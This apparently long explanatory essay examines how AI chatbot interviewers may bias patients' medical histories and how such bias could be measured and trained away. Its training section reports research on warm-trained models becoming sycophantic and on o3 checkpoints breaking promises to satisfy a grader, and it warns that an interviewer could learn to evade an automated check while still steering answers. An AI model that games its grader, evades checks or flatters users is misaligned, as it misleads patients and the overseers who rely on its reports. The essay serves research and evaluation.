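Any bias in a medical history taken by a chatbot has to be weighed against the shortcomings of one taken by a clinician. Singh Ospina and colleagues, in *Eliciting the Patient's Agenda*, analysed recordings of 112 medical visits. In just 40 of them (36%), the clinician asked what the patient wanted to discuss. In 27 of those 40, the clinician interrupted the answer, after a median of 11 seconds.

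Yeung (2019) objected that this sounds worse than it is. Uninterrupted patients needed a median of only 6 seconds to state their concern, so at least half of the interrupted patients should also have finished by 11 seconds. That does not quite follow, because the uninterrupted patients were probably those with the least to say. Someone who needs only 6 seconds will usually finish before a clinician can interrupt.

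*Review of interruptions in a pediatric subspecialty outpatient clinic* cites studies of adults that found somewhat longer waits, of 12 to 23 seconds before the first interruption. A patient's opening statement takes only about 30 seconds on average, according to *The person-based development and realist evaluation of a pre-consultation form*, which evaluated a form that patients fill in before seeing a family doctor. Doctors often interrupt because they have little time, or because the patient is telling them something they already know.

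A text chatbot can steer the conversation with its next question, even though it can't interrupt a patient mid-sentence. The supervisors in Boston praised AMIE for redirecting unfocused accounts towards the important clinical details, and doctors who interrupt are often trying to do much the same. In both cases, a patient could lose the chance to mention something that seemed irrelevant. A form with a large empty box might give her more freedom than a doctor or a chatbot, and would be a useful comparison in a future trial.

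Patients also hold things back on purpose. In *Prevalence of and Factors Associated With Patient Nondisclosure of Medically Relevant Information* (2018), Levy, Scherer and colleagues asked two groups of American adults online whether they had ever avoided telling a clinician any of seven things. The answer was yes for 81% of 2,011 people with an average age of 36, and for 61% of 2,499 people aged 50 or over.

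| Ever avoided telling a clinician that they | Younger group | Aged 50 or over |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreed with a recommendation | 46% | 31% |
| Did not understand instructions | 32% | 24% |
| Had an unhealthy diet | 25% | 20% |
| Did not take medication as instructed | 23% | 18% |
| Did not exercise | 22% | 22% |
| Took a certain medication | 16% | 10% |
| Took someone else's prescription medication | 14% | 9% |

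These figures cover a whole lifetime of visits, so they do not mean that most patients withhold something at any one appointment. None of the seven items is a symptom, and the two most common concern how patients respond to advice, which would rarely come up when a chatbot takes a history. Neither group was a random sample. People who hide things from doctors may well hide some from surveys too, which would make the true figures higher. A later survey, *Assessment of Patient Nondisclosures to Clinicians of Experiencing Imminent Threats*, found that many people in potentially life-threatening situations, such as abuse, had not told a clinician about them, and that women and younger people were more likely to have withheld this.

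A chatbot might address some of the reasons people gave for withholding information. In the younger group, people cited not wanting to take up the clinician's time for 45% of the things they had withheld, and a chatbot could largely remove that worry. Fear of being judged or lectured was much more common, at 82%. A chatbot might reduce that fear in the moment, but the doctor still reads the transcript. A chatbot would not help people who didn't want the information in their medical record (35%), and could make them more reluctant, because it records every word.

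### From an answer to a decision

A biased history can affect a decision in three places. The chatbot determines which symptoms enter the record, a summary determines how they look to the doctor, and the doctor then decides what to ask about.

AMIE chose its questions partly to test its working diagnoses. Experienced doctors do the same, and it is efficient, but an early guess then affects which symptoms the patient reports. Suppose a man reports headaches and the chatbot's working diagnosis is migraine. It asks whether light bothers him and whether he feels sick, and he says yes to both, perhaps because the questions are leading. It doesn't ask about his jaw, which hurts when he chews, a possible sign of an inflamed artery that can cause blindness.

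In the Boston study, AMIE often had the right diagnosis on its list from the first exchange. When it did not, further questions generally didn't help, but its confidence rose about as much as when it did. Brodeur and colleagues compare this to premature closure, when a doctor settles on a diagnosis too early. They measured the effect on AMIE's diagnoses, not on the patients' answers, but a chatbot that keeps asking about the wrong diagnosis will probably collect a history that fits it.

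A summary can then make uncertain answers look certain. The man said, "I suppose bright light is a bit annoying", and the summary lists "photophobia", the medical term for sensitivity to light. The jaw pain is missing from the summary because nobody asked about it, but a busy doctor could easily assume that the chatbot asked and the patient said no.

AMIE asked patients to correct its understanding before it gave its assessment. This should catch plain errors, such as recording the wrong knee. It may be less likely to catch a slight exaggeration, since respondents in the NORC experiment accepted most of the categories that coders thought were wrong. Doctors can check a summary against the transcript, but not all of them will. In 16 of the 60 visits for which the Boston doctors returned surveys, they had not had a chance to read the transcript or the summary beforehand.

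Finally, the history influences what the doctor asks. Anchoring is the tendency to rely too much on the first information you get. *Evidence for Anchoring Bias During Physician Decision-Making* (Ly, Shekelle and Song, 2023) covers about 108,000 people with heart failure who came to US veterans' emergency departments short of breath. Heart failure often causes breathlessness, but a blood clot in the lungs can too. Before a doctor saw the patient, staff briefly noted the reason for the visit. When that note mentioned heart failure, doctors were 4.6 percentage points less likely to test for a clot, compared with an average testing rate of about 13%.

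Staff may have mentioned heart failure mainly when it looked like the cause, in which case the doctors would have been right to test less. But clots eventually turned up about equally often whether or not the note mentioned heart failure. That comparison is not very precise, because clots were rare and only about 4% of the notes mentioned heart failure. The study is still fairly good evidence that a few words written before a visit can change what a doctor looks for, even though the doctor is free to ignore them.

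AMIE gave doctors much more than a few words, including a history and suggested diagnoses. In 44 surveys, doctors who had read this material reported that it helped them prepare in 33 cases and had definitely or probably changed what they did in 25. The surveys don't show whether those changes were improvements. The supervisors, too, warned about anchoring. Because doctors saw both the history and the diagnoses, the study can't separate their effects. An AI interviewer that only passed on symptoms would presumably anchor doctors less, though a history full of migraine symptoms would still suggest migraine.

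Doctors also said that AMIE shifted their visits from gathering information to verifying it. This saves time, but it changes how they word their questions. A doctor who has read the transcript might ask the man, "So light bothers you?" rather than saying, "Tell me about the headaches." A second yes from him would add little to the first, as with the tired patient whom a chatbot asked about dizziness.

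Tests and examinations can catch errors that the AI's questions introduce. A scan's result does not depend on how a chatbot asked about pain, but a doctor has to think of ordering the scan. Errors are more likely to go uncorrected when the decision rests almost entirely on what the patient reports, as it does with depression.

### Eighty patients who score 9

Suppose a clinic has a neutral chatbot ask 2,000 patients the nine questions of the PHQ-9, and doctors further assess everyone who scores 10 or more. Of these patients, 300 score at least 10 and another 80 score 9. Now suppose the clinic switches to a warmer version that adds one point to everyone's score.

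All 80 those patients now score 10. The number sent for assessment rises from 300 to 380, a 27% increase, although nobody's mood has changed. The other 1,920 patients stay on the same side of the threshold. The 80 patients' summaries also change from "mild depression", which includes a score of 9, to "moderate depression", which starts at 10. A doctor who reads "moderate depression" before the visit may start with a different assumption than one who reads "mild depression".

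The extra assessments may be worthwhile. Suppose that 20 of the 80 people really are depressed, and that each assessment takes half an hour. With the warm chatbot, doctors spend 40 more hours on assessments and find 20 people whom the neutral one would have missed. Some clinics would gladly accept two hours per case.

But a clinic that wanted to assess all 380 people could have kept the neutral chatbot and lowered its threshold from 10 to 9. It would have assessed the same people, and the doctors would have known why. The warm chatbot in effect lowers the threshold without anyone deciding to, and the records wrongly show 80 people with moderate symptoms. If a later update makes the chatbot less warm, the clinic may conclude that its patients are getting better.

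### How the law treats a tool that only prepares a decision

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, puts the heaviest duties on systems it classes as high-risk. A system can fall into that class if its use is on a list, which includes deciding who is eligible for public benefits and sorting emergency patients by urgency. Article 6(3) exempts a listed system if it poses no significant risk of harm, "including by not materially influencing the outcome of decision making". A system can qualify for the exemption if it only performs a preparatory task for an assessment. The provider has to document why it thinks the exemption applies.

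According to the Act's preamble, a preparatory task, such as translating documents or indexing files, should have very little effect on the assessment that follows. An AI interviewer also prepares for an assessment, but that assessment may depend almost entirely on the answers the interviewer collects. A company could argue that its interviewer fits the exemption, while a regulator could reply that it materially influences the outcome.

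The exemption never covers a system that profiles people. In EU law, profiling includes the automated use of personal data to evaluate someone's health, so a chatbot that calculates a depression score is probably profiling, while one that only passes on a transcript may not be.

The exemption may not matter much for medical software. Taking a history before an ordinary appointment isn't clearly on the list of high-risk uses. But a medical device that needs an outside assessment before sale is high-risk under a separate rule, which has no exemption for preparatory tasks. EU device rules generally require such an assessment for software that provides information for diagnostic decisions. AMIE suggests diagnoses, so it would probably count as high-risk. A chatbot that only collects symptoms is a less certain case, and its classification would depend largely on what its maker says it is for.

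Under the EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, the high-risk rules were to apply from August 2026 for the listed uses and from August 2027 for products such as medical devices. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to as late as December 2027 and August 2028, respectively.

EU data protection law also restricts fully automated decisions, which can include steps described as preparatory. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court of Justice ruled that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score when deciding whether to grant a loan. By the same reasoning, a chatbot's depression score might count as a decision if a clinic turned away everyone who scored below 10 without further review. It probably would not if a doctor weighed the score against what the patient said in person.

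## How the bias can be detected

If a clinic's chatbot adds a point to every depression score, the clinic cannot detect this from the scores alone, because the same chatbot interviews everyone and there is no other interviewer to compare it with. A clinic with several human interviewers can compare their results. If patients are randomly assigned to nurses, and one nurse's patients average 9 while another's average 6, a gap too large to be due to chance must come from the nurses.

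### What many interviewers reveal and one does not

Survey researchers use ρ (the Greek letter rho) for the share of all the variation in answers that comes from who conducted the interview. Even a small ρ matters, because interviewers repeat their influence in every interview. Footman (2021), in *Interviewer effects on abortion reporting*, gives the formula for how much this inflates the variance of a survey's average, which statisticians call the design effect:

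design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the average number of interviews per interviewer. If each interviewer conducts 50 interviews and ρ is 0.02, the design effect is 1 + 49 × 0.02 = 1.98. The variance of the average almost doubles, so the average from 10,000 interviews by 200 interviewers is only as precise as one from about 5,050 independent answers.

In most face-to-face surveys ρ, the share of variation in answers attributable to interviewers, is below 0.02, according to Footman, but it can be far higher on sensitive topics. *Interviewer effects on underreporting of traditional contraceptive use* puts it at about 29% in an Indian survey. *The influence of interviewers on survey responses among female sex workers* reports 37% for PHQ-9 scores in a Zambian trial. The trial's 16 interviewers collected 930 of these scores, about 58 each, which makes the design effect about 22. The scores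 therefore estimate the average only as precisely as about 42 independent ones would.

These figures measure interviewers' influence only if the interviewers spoke to similar people. The Zambian researchers assigned interviewers at random within each town, but *Determinants of unit nonresponse in multi-mode data collection* notes that this is expensive and hard to organise. In the surveys Footman analysed, each area had a single interviewer, so some of the apparent influence may come from real differences between areas.

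Suppose one chatbot collects 10,000 PHQ-9 scores with a standard deviation of 5. The standard error of the average, its typical error from chance alone, is 5 / √10,000 = 0.05. If the true average is 7 and the chatbot adds half a point to everyone's score, the clinic will report an average of about 7.5, with a 95% range of 7.4 to 7.6. The bias is ten times the standard error, but the clinic can't detect it from these scores because they all shifted by the same amount. Collecting more interviews would narrow the range without removing the bias. With only 100 interviews, the standard error would be 0.5, as large as the bias, and the clinic would at least report a suitably wide range.

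A bias of half a point would not be unusual. If scores have a standard deviation of 5 and interviewers account for only 2% of the variance (ρ = 0.02), a human interviewer typically shifts scores about 0.7 points above or below the average across interviewers (5 × √0.02). Among 200 interviewers, most of these shifts cancel out. If a chatbot differs from the average human interviewer by as much as a typical human does, it shifts every score by about 0.7 points in the same direction.

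*AI Telephone Surveying* (Leybzon, Tirumala and colleagues, 2025) describes a small bias of this kind in a March 2025 telephone survey. The AI interviewer offered people options including "very liberal" and "somewhat liberal", but when someone just said "liberal", it recorded "somewhat liberal" without asking which they meant. A table of results would have shown slightly too many moderates and no sign of a problem. The researchers found the mistake by reviewing the calls, and changed the system so that it asked.

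### Assigning people to different versions at random

Researchers can compare AI interviewers by building several versions of the chatbot and randomly assigning people to them. This is much easier than randomly assigning people to human interviewers, who have to travel and can't work at all hours. The versions can share the same underlying model. The five AI interviewers in *InterviewPlayground* (Ivey, Liang and colleagues, 2026) all ran on GPT-5.4 mini but behaved quite differently because their designers had given them different instructions and structures.

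Randomly assigning people to a warm or a neutral chatbot can show that a warm manner changes answers and by how much, but not which version's answers are closer to the truth. It also misses any bias the two versions share. If both ask "No headaches, I hope?", patients may underreport headaches to both, and the comparison would not reveal it. Chatbots from different companies might also share such habits, since they learned from much of the same text.

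The result is easiest to interpret if the versions differ in only one respect. For example, a chatbot that writes its own follow-up questions usually also asks more questions than a form does, and either difference could affect what people disclose. *What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You* (2026) separates the two by also asking everyone the same four follow-up questions. The Ohio State experiment on political opinions lacked a control like this.

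### Checking answers against a record

To find out which version is more accurate, researchers need evidence from outside the interview, usually medical records. In the comparisons with health records that Footman cites from high-income countries, between 35% and 80% of people accurately reported their abortions. To find overreporting as well, researchers would have to check people whose records show no abortion, as the Detroit study did for illnesses.

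Medical records also have gaps. They omit a headache that never led to an appointment, and much of what they contain is based on what the patient told a doctor. If she told both the doctor and the chatbot that she hardly drinks, her record will match her chatbot answer even if both are false.

Biological tests avoid this problem. A saliva test for cotinine, which the body makes from nicotine, can show whether someone who denies smoking has used nicotine in the past few days. But it can't show whether they smoked last winter, and no such test exists for sadness or a dizzy spell. Tests and records therefore work best for behaviour and diagnosed illness, but a chatbot's manner may have the most influence on how people report vague symptoms, which these methods can't check.

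### Interviewing people again

Repeating the interview shows how stable the answers are. If a patient says on Monday that they have two bad nights a week and on Thursday that they have five, at least one answer doesn't describe a typical week well. But stable answers can still be biased, because the two scores will match if the same warm chatbot adds one point to the patient's score both times.

Changing the interviewer between the interviews is more informative. Half of the patients could talk to the warm version first, and the other half to the neutral one first. As in the HopeBot study, comparing patients with themselves makes small shifts easier to detect but lets people repeat answers they remember. They may also come to believe something that the first chatbot suggested, as the robbery witnesses did. A longer gap between the interviews makes people less likely to repeat remembered answers,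 but it doesn't necessarily remove the suggested beliefs, and it gives the symptoms time to change.

### Asking indirectly

A list experiment estimates how many people are hiding something without asking anyone to admit it. Researchers randomly give half of the participants a list of, say, four harmless statements, and the other half the same list plus "I have taken someone else's prescription medication". Participants say how many statements are true of them, but not which ones. If the averages are 1.90 and 2.15, then about 25% of people have taken someone else's medication. If only 15% admit it when the chatbot asks directly, about 10% of people are probably hiding it.

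List experiments give less precise estimates than direct questions. With 1,000 people per list and a standard deviation of 1 in the counts, the plausible range around that 25% runs from about 16% to 34%, while the range around the direct answer would be about 13% to 17%. Footman adds that list experiments produce no data about individuals and leave no room for follow-up questions, so they can test a chatbot but cannot replace it. They also detect only what people knowingly conceal. If a sympathetic remark has convinced a woman that her ordinary tiredness is a symptom, she will count it on the list too.

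Other indirect questions can increase the interviewer's influence. Footman analysed about 20,000 interviews with women in Côte d'Ivoire, Nigeria and the Indian state of Rajasthan. Interviewers accounted for 7% to 24% of the variation in answers when they asked women whether they had ever "removed a pregnancy", 9% to 26% when they asked about the woman's closest friend instead, and 17% to 32% when they used the gentler phrase "regulate a period". Footman suggests that fewer women understood the gentler phrase, which would leave more for the interviewer to explain.

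### Simulated patients

Researchers can also have a chatbot interview another program that plays a patient. If they decide in advance that the patient sleeps badly two nights a week and has no headaches, they know what an accurate interview would record. They can repeat the interview with the same patient a thousand times and change one word of the chatbot's instructions. A simulated caller who says only "liberal" would have revealed the telephone interviewer's mistake before it affected a real person.

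Ivey and colleagues provide the best evidence on how realistic such simulations are, though they simulated participants in research interviews rather than patients. Each simulated person has a short biography, 200 invented memories and a low, medium or high level of each of six traits, such as willingness to disclose. When the interviewer asks a question, the program retrieves the five most relevant memories, with some random error if the simulated person has a poor memory, and a language model writes the reply.

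The researchers then had the five AI interviewers question both simulated people and 450 real ones about weight management, Asian American identity and politics, and the use of AI at work, which gave 15 pairs of studies to compare. Interviewers that asked simulated people more leading questions also asked real people more of them, with a correlation of 0.98. The correlation for participants' comfort was only 0.60. Three experts who read short excerpts rated the simulated people 3.51 out of 4 for realism and the real ones 3.34, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

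A simulation seems to predict quite well how an interviewer will behave, but it is a much weaker guide to how people will react, which determines the bias. The researchers instructed the program to play people with poor memories as often accepting a detail that a question presupposes. If one of these simulated people agrees that she has headaches because the chatbot asked how bad they get, this shows only that the program followed its instructions. Nobody has measured whether real people accept such details as often.

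Simulated people were also too open about their discomfort. They said things like "I don't really want to get into it", and the interviewer moved on. Real people more often said nothing to the interviewer, so it kept probing, and they complained in the survey afterwards. A symptom interviewer might misjudge a patient who hides embarrassment in this way. Ivey and colleagues also left out people who deliberately mislead an interviewer and people with mental or physical impairments, and a clinic would see both.

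### Auditing the questions

An audit examines what the interviewer said. It needs no record of the truth, and a language model can read thousands of transcripts cheaply. Anugraha, Padmakumar and Yang (2026), in *SparkMe*, audited two AI interviewers that had questioned 70 workers about AI in their jobs. Chance assigned 35 people to SparkMe, which plans its questions by simulating how the conversation might continue, and 35 to an older system called MimiTalk. A language model trained to apply scoring rules then rated the questions on this scale:

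| Score | What it means |
|---|---|
| 1 | The question suggests an answer, and the reply may not reflect the person's own experience |
| 2 | The question suggests an answer, but the person shows no sign of going along with it |
| 3 | The question introduces a topic or follows the person's logic without adding assumptions |
| 4 | The question repeats or extends what the person said |
| 5 | The question uses only the person's own ideas or universal ones |

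The researchers found scores 3, 4 and 5 too similar to separate, so they counted them all as 3. SparkMe averaged 2.958 out of 3 and MimiTalk 2.973. Only two of SparkMe's questions and three of MimiTalk's received a 1. One of MimiTalk's was "Why do you feel that none of your tasks are suitable for automation?" That question is leading unless the interviewee had just said that none of their tasks were suitable.

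Even an average of 2.958 implies that about 4% of SparkMe's questions were at least mildly leading, or one or two in an interview of 40 questions. Five interviewing experts who read 20 of the transcripts were more critical. On a five-point scale for avoiding assumptions and framing, they gave SparkMe 3.75 and MimiTalk 4.20, a difference that could be due to chance. They said SparkMe sometimes asked "highly framed" questions that could restrict what people said.

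Another weakness of the scale is that a leading question gets the worst score only if the reply looks suspicious. A person thoroughly misled by a question will probably answer sincerely and in detail, so the most effective leading questions could score a 2.

The accuracy of an automated audit also depends on the model that does it. *Requirements Elicitation Follow-Up Question Generation* (Shen, Singhal and Breaux, 2025) tested whether GPT-4o could recognise the mistakes of human interviewers who asked people how they choose things like apartments and clinics. The model and a human analyst each checked 30 questions for 14 kinds of mistake, and they agreed on 81% of the 420 judgments. If both had flagged mistakes at random, as often as they actually did, they would have agreed on about 52%.

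The overall figure hides large differences. The number of mistakes that both flagged follows from the paper's other figures.

| Mistake | Analyst flagged | GPT-4o flagged | Both flagged | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question unsuitable for this person | 5 | 0 | 0 | 83% |
| Jargon | 7 | 1 | 1 | 80% |
| Several kinds of requirement in one question | 7 | 12 | 6 | 77% |
| Accepting an unclear answer | 20 | 16 | 12 | 60% |

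GPT-4o agreed with the analyst 83% of the time on whether questions were unsuitable, but it found none of the unsuitable ones. When a mistake is rare, an auditor that never reports it will still agree with a human reviewer most of the time. Similarly, an auditor that marked every SparkMe question as clean would be right about 96% of the time. Anyone who relies on an automated audit should therefore check what share of known leading questions it catches, for example by planting some in the transcripts.

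The GPT-4o test did not include leading questions among its 14 mistakes, it had only one human analyst, and the model is now old. Ivey and colleagues had the newer Gemini 3.1 Pro look for leading questions. Its agreement with the typical human rating was 0.70, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The human raters' agreement with one another was 0.68, so the model did about as well as another expert would have.

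The auditor also needs the recordings, because transcripts can contain errors. *Mic Drop or Data Flop?* (Tirumala, Jain and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that real-time speech recognition gets about 11% of words wrong, compared with about 5% for the best systems that don't have to work in real time. If a voice interviewer mishears "I'm not dizzy" as "I'm now dizzy", the transcript will contain the error, and only the recording can reveal it. Summaries need checking too, because they "may omit, reorganize, or alter details" (*AI-Conducted Interviews in Empirical Software Engineering*, 2026).

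### What an audit of single questions misses

An interviewer can bias people's answers without asking leading questions. Suppose a chatbot asks 200 patients about dizziness, and 60 say yes and 140 say no. Its only follow-up is "Could you tell me a bit more about that?", which any audit would pass. Suppose also that thinking it over makes one person in ten change their answer, whether they first said yes or no.

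| When the chatbot follows up | Patients recorded as dizzy |
|---|---|
| Never | 60 |
| Only after a yes | 54 |
| Only after a no | 74 |
| After every answer | 68 |

The question stays the same, but the total ranges from 54 to 74 depending on who hears it. The psychiatrists in the suicide-risk films asked follow-up questions after a yes and moved on after a no, and a chatbot could easily do the same.

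Praise has a similar problem. A single "Thank you, that's really helpful" is harmless, but if a patient hears it after each of six symptoms she reports and never after the three she denies, she may work out which answers get praised. Ivey and colleagues count an interviewer's supportive remarks, but a total of six doesn't show whether the remarks all followed yeses or were spread evenly over yeses and noes.

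Tone is even harder to audit in a voice interview, because a transcript doesn't record it. For example, the question "And you're sleeping all right?" can sound curious or hopeful.

An auditor can detect some of this bias by reading whole conversations and comparing how often the chatbot approves after a patient reports a symptom with how often it approves after a patient denies one. If the figures are 80% and 20%, the chatbot is rewarding reports of symptoms, even if each sentence looks neutral on its own. The auditor can make the same comparison for follow-up questions, and can check whether the chatbot probes some groups of patients more than others. These checks show only that the chatbot had the opportunity to bias people. Some patients will ignore the praise, and the transcript can't show what patients would have said without it.

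### A test for a symptom interviewer

A trial that measures the bias itself would have to combine random assignment with a measure of the truth. Suppose a clinic wants to test a chatbot that asks the PHQ-9. Simulated patients and an audit would come first, to catch recording mistakes and badly worded questions cheaply. The trial would then randomly assign patients to one of four versions:

- **Neutral:** fixed questions, the same fixed follow-ups for everyone, and plain acknowledgements such as "Thank you, I've noted that."
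- **Warm:** the same questions and follow-ups, with equally kind remarks whatever the patient answers.
- **Approving:** the same again, but with kind remarks only after the patient reports a symptom.
- **Adaptive:** neutral in manner, but the model writes its own follow-ups, the same number as in the other versions.

The other three versions each differ from the neutral one in only one way. For example, if only the approving version raised scores, the clinic could keep a kind chatbot but change the timing of its kindness.

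For the truth measure, patients would keep a diary on their phones for the two weeks before the interview. Each evening they would tick the symptoms they had that day, with no chatbot commenting. Because the PHQ-9 covers the same two weeks, the researchers can convert the diary into a score. They might count two to seven days as "several days", eight to eleven as "more than half the days" and twelve or more as "nearly every day", provided they set these limits in advance. The diary should probably leave out suicidal thoughts, which need an immediate response, so the comparison would cover eight of the nine questions.

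Because the diary comes first, the interview can't influence it. The diary also shows how ill the people who abandoned the chat were, so the researchers can check whether dropout explains any difference in scores.

The diary is still a self-report, and a patient who hides low mood from everyone will hide it there too. The researchers could add a question about smoking and test everyone's saliva for cotinine. This would show whether any version gets more honest answers about something people tend to conceal.

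If the diaries average 7.5 points in every group, while the neutral chatbot records an average of 7.0 and the warm one 8.0, then the neutral chatbot's scores are half a point too low on average and the warm one's are half a point too high. Comparing only the two chatbots would suggest that warmth inflates scores by a full point. The researchers would also have to count missed and false symptoms separately.

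The trial should be able to detect a half-point effect, which is 0.1 standard deviations. Comparing three versions with the neutral one increases the risk of a false positive, so the researchers need a stricter significance threshold. The usual formula then gives about 2,100 people per version. The diary reduces this number because it predicts some of the differences between patients' scores. If diary and chatbot scores correlate at 0.7, the trial needs about half as many people (1 − 0.7² = 0.51), or roughly 1,070 per version and 4,300 in total.

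Ticking boxes in a diary for two weeks may also make people unusually accurate, which would hide a bias that affects ordinary patients. Interviewing another 400 people per version who keep no diary would show whether a difference of a point or more appears among them. That brings the total to about 5,900 people. An AI can easily conduct that many interviews, so most of the cost would come from recruiting patients and getting them to keep up their diaries.

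The researchers should name the subgroups before they collect any data. Schooling is an obvious choice, since it seemed to determine whether praise helped the women in Detroit. If warmth raised scores by half a point in one half of the patients and lowered them by half a point in the other, the average effect would be zero, but the effects in the two halves would differ by a full point. Detecting a difference between two subgroups takes four times as many people as detecting an overall effect of the same size. This difference is twice the half-point effect, though, and doubling the size cuts the number needed to a quarter, so the same 1,070 people per version are enough if the two halves are about equal in size.

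The result would apply only to the model and instructions tested. When the company updates the model, the clinic could rerun the simulated patients and the audit within a day, then keep a randomly chosen group of patients on the old version for a few weeks. If the two versions' averages differ, at least one of them is biased, and the clinic would need new diaries to find out which.

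## How an interviewer could be trained to bias less

No published study seems to have trained an AI interviewer to ask about symptoms and then shown that patients' answers became more accurate. Researchers have tested parts of this approach by training chatbots to be warmer and counting how many more mistakes they made, training a program to choose questions for simulated job seekers, and letting people edit their interviews afterwards. The most direct remedy, rewarding an interviewer for accurate reports, is still a proposal.

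A chatbot first learns to predict text, and developers then train it further in two main ways. In fine-tuning, it learns to imitate example replies. In reinforcement learning, it writes replies, a grader scores them, and training makes replies like the high-scoring ones more likely. The grader can be a person, a program trained on people's ratings, or an automatic test.

Both methods could make an interviewer too agreeable. People often soften the truth to be kind, so a model that imitates kind writing may also learn to avoid contradicting anyone. Raters may prefer a kind reply to a correct one. Patients are especially poor judges of an interview's accuracy, because they can tell whether the chatbot was pleasant but not whether its questions made them overstate their headaches.

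### Training chatbots to be warmer

In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) tested how warmth affects five models, from a small version of Llama to GPT-4o. They had GPT-4o rewrite the replies in 1,617 real ChatGPT conversations in a warmer style without changing their content, then fine-tuned the models on the rewritten conversations. *Nature* published the final version in April 2026 under a slightly more cautious title, *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*.

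The researchers asked the original and warm models questions about general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine. The original models got between 4% and 35% wrong, depending on the subject. The table shows how much higher the warm models' error rate was, on average, when the user added something personal to the question.

| What the user added | Extra errors by the warm models |
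|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.4 percentage points |
| Admiration or deference towards the model | 5.2 |
| Sadness | 11.9 |
| A wrong belief, such as "I think the answer is London" | 11.0 |
| A wrong belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

These averages are smaller than the 10-to-30-point increase reported in the paper's abstract, but they are still large for training that was supposed to change only the style.

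These models were tested on answering questions, so applying the result to interviewers is an extrapolation. An interviewer rarely needs to recall facts, but it does need to notice when a patient's account is inconsistent. Suppose a woman describes two headaches in the past month and then says, sadly, that they are constant. A good interviewer would ask which is right. A chatbot that behaved like the warm models might reply that constant headaches sound exhausting, and record them as constant. The warm models did worse when users expressed sadness, and many people interviewed about depression will be sad.

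### Whether warmth caused the mistakes

Fine-tuning can make a model worse at things it wasn't trained on, whatever the style of the examples. To check for this, Ibrahim and colleagues also trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style (direct, concise and unemotional). The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points above those of the original models to 13 points below. Instructing a model to be warm, without training it, also tended to increase errors, but less consistently.

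In *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (2026), Shi, Mehreen and colleagues objected that the original experiment had no neutral version. They fine-tuned three small models on 15,870 ChatGPT conversations, once with the replies unchanged and once with warm rewrites. The table shows their results, averaged across the three models, on tests that both teams used.

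| Share of answers correct | Before training | After neutral training | After warm training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common misconceptions | 76% | 69% | 71% |
| General knowledge | 56% | 49% | 50% |
| Medical exam questions | 64% | 59% | 59% |

Neutral training lowered these three scores as much as warm training did. Shi and colleagues attribute the drop to the mismatch between the rambling training conversations and the short test questions. When they instead used a smaller set of training examples that resembled the tests, warm training barely lowered the scores.

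The two results may both be right. Shi and colleagues used only small models and about ten times as many conversations, and in the earlier experiment, only the smallest model's general knowledge clearly suffered. Fine-tuning itself may therefore explain much of the damage in small models, but the comparison with cold training is still fairly good evidence that warmth contributed in the larger ones.

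The reply provides less evidence on whether warm training increases agreement with users, which matters more for an interviewer than exam scores do. In its sycophancy test, the three models resisted the user's opinion only about 4% to 6% of the time before warm training, so the training could hardly make them worse. The reply also didn't repeat the test in which users add a wrong belief to a factual question.

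### Learning what the grader wants

Reinforcement learning carries a different risk because the model can learn to maximize the score instead of serving the purpose behind it. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) looked for this in versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points during training.

They fine-tuned two copies of each version, each on a different set of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task, while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. The other set reversed these preferences. Both copies then faced a coding task they could complete only by breaking an explicit promise.

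| How often the model broke its promise | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 points to 78, so the later version's behavior depended far more on its prediction of what the grader wanted. A released model might behave better, because neither version had received safety training and the tendency grew on only some tasks.

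An interviewer with the same tendency would be hard to correct. If its developer rewards high user ratings, it may learn to praise every disclosure. If the developer then adds an automatic check for leading questions, the interviewer may learn to avoid the wordings the check catches while still following up only on the answers it favours. Højmark and colleagues warn that such a model can score well on tests of its behaviour because it is optimising for the test.

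### Choosing what to reward

Suppose a patient has five symptoms. Interviewer A gets her to report four of them and nothing false. Interviewer B gets her to report all five, along with three she doesn't have, and she enjoys talking to B more.

| | Interviewer A | Interviewer B | Which one the reward favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient's rating out of 5 | 4.0 | 4.6 | B |
| Number of symptoms reported | 4 | 8 | B |
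| True reports minus false reports | 4 | 2 | A |

A developer who rewards ratings or the length of the symptom list will get more interviewers like B. Rewarding the number of true reports minus the number of false ones favours interviewers like A.

The subtraction treats a missed symptom and a false one as equally bad, which a clinic may not want. The clinic could instead set the reward to true reports − w × false reports, where w is how much a false report counts relative to a true one. A then scores 4 and B scores 5 − 3w, so A scores higher only if w is more than 1/3. A clinic that worries more about missed symptoms could set w to 0.2, which gives B the higher score, 4.4.

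Ibrahim and colleagues suggest rewarding warmth and accuracy together, but they haven't tried it. The result would depend on how much weight accuracy gets. If the reward were the patient's rating, plus λ for each true report and minus λ for each false one, A would score 4.0 + 4λ and B would score 4.6 + 2λ. The developer would still be training interviewers like B if λ were below 0.3.

Shi and colleagues rewarded a model directly for empathy, with extra terms for the length and quality of its replies. The model became more empathetic, but it also became worse at recalling facts, less honest and slightly more sycophantic. This was a single run with one small model, so it is only weak evidence of what a badly balanced reward might do.

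Rewarding an interviewer for eliciting true reports requires knowing what the truth is. That is easy with simulated patients, but a model could learn to interview them well and real people badly. Symptom diaries from real patients would be a more convincing check, but training would probably take thousands of interviews scored against them. A single score at the end of an interview also doesn't show which of its 30 questions helped or did harm.

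### Training a program to choose questions

*Equitable Evaluation via Elicitation* (Du, Dwork and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to training an interviewer against bias, although its subject is job skills. Equally skilled people can describe themselves very differently, because some promote themselves and others are modest. The paper cites LinkedIn's finding that American women listed 11% fewer skills than men on their profiles, even with similar jobs and experience. Patients presumably differ similarly, with some describing a bad back as agony and others as a nuisance.

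The training worked as follows:

1. The researchers collected public profiles from a large professional networking site and fine-tuned a small Llama model to write a person's self-summary from the rest of the profile. This model played the job seekers.
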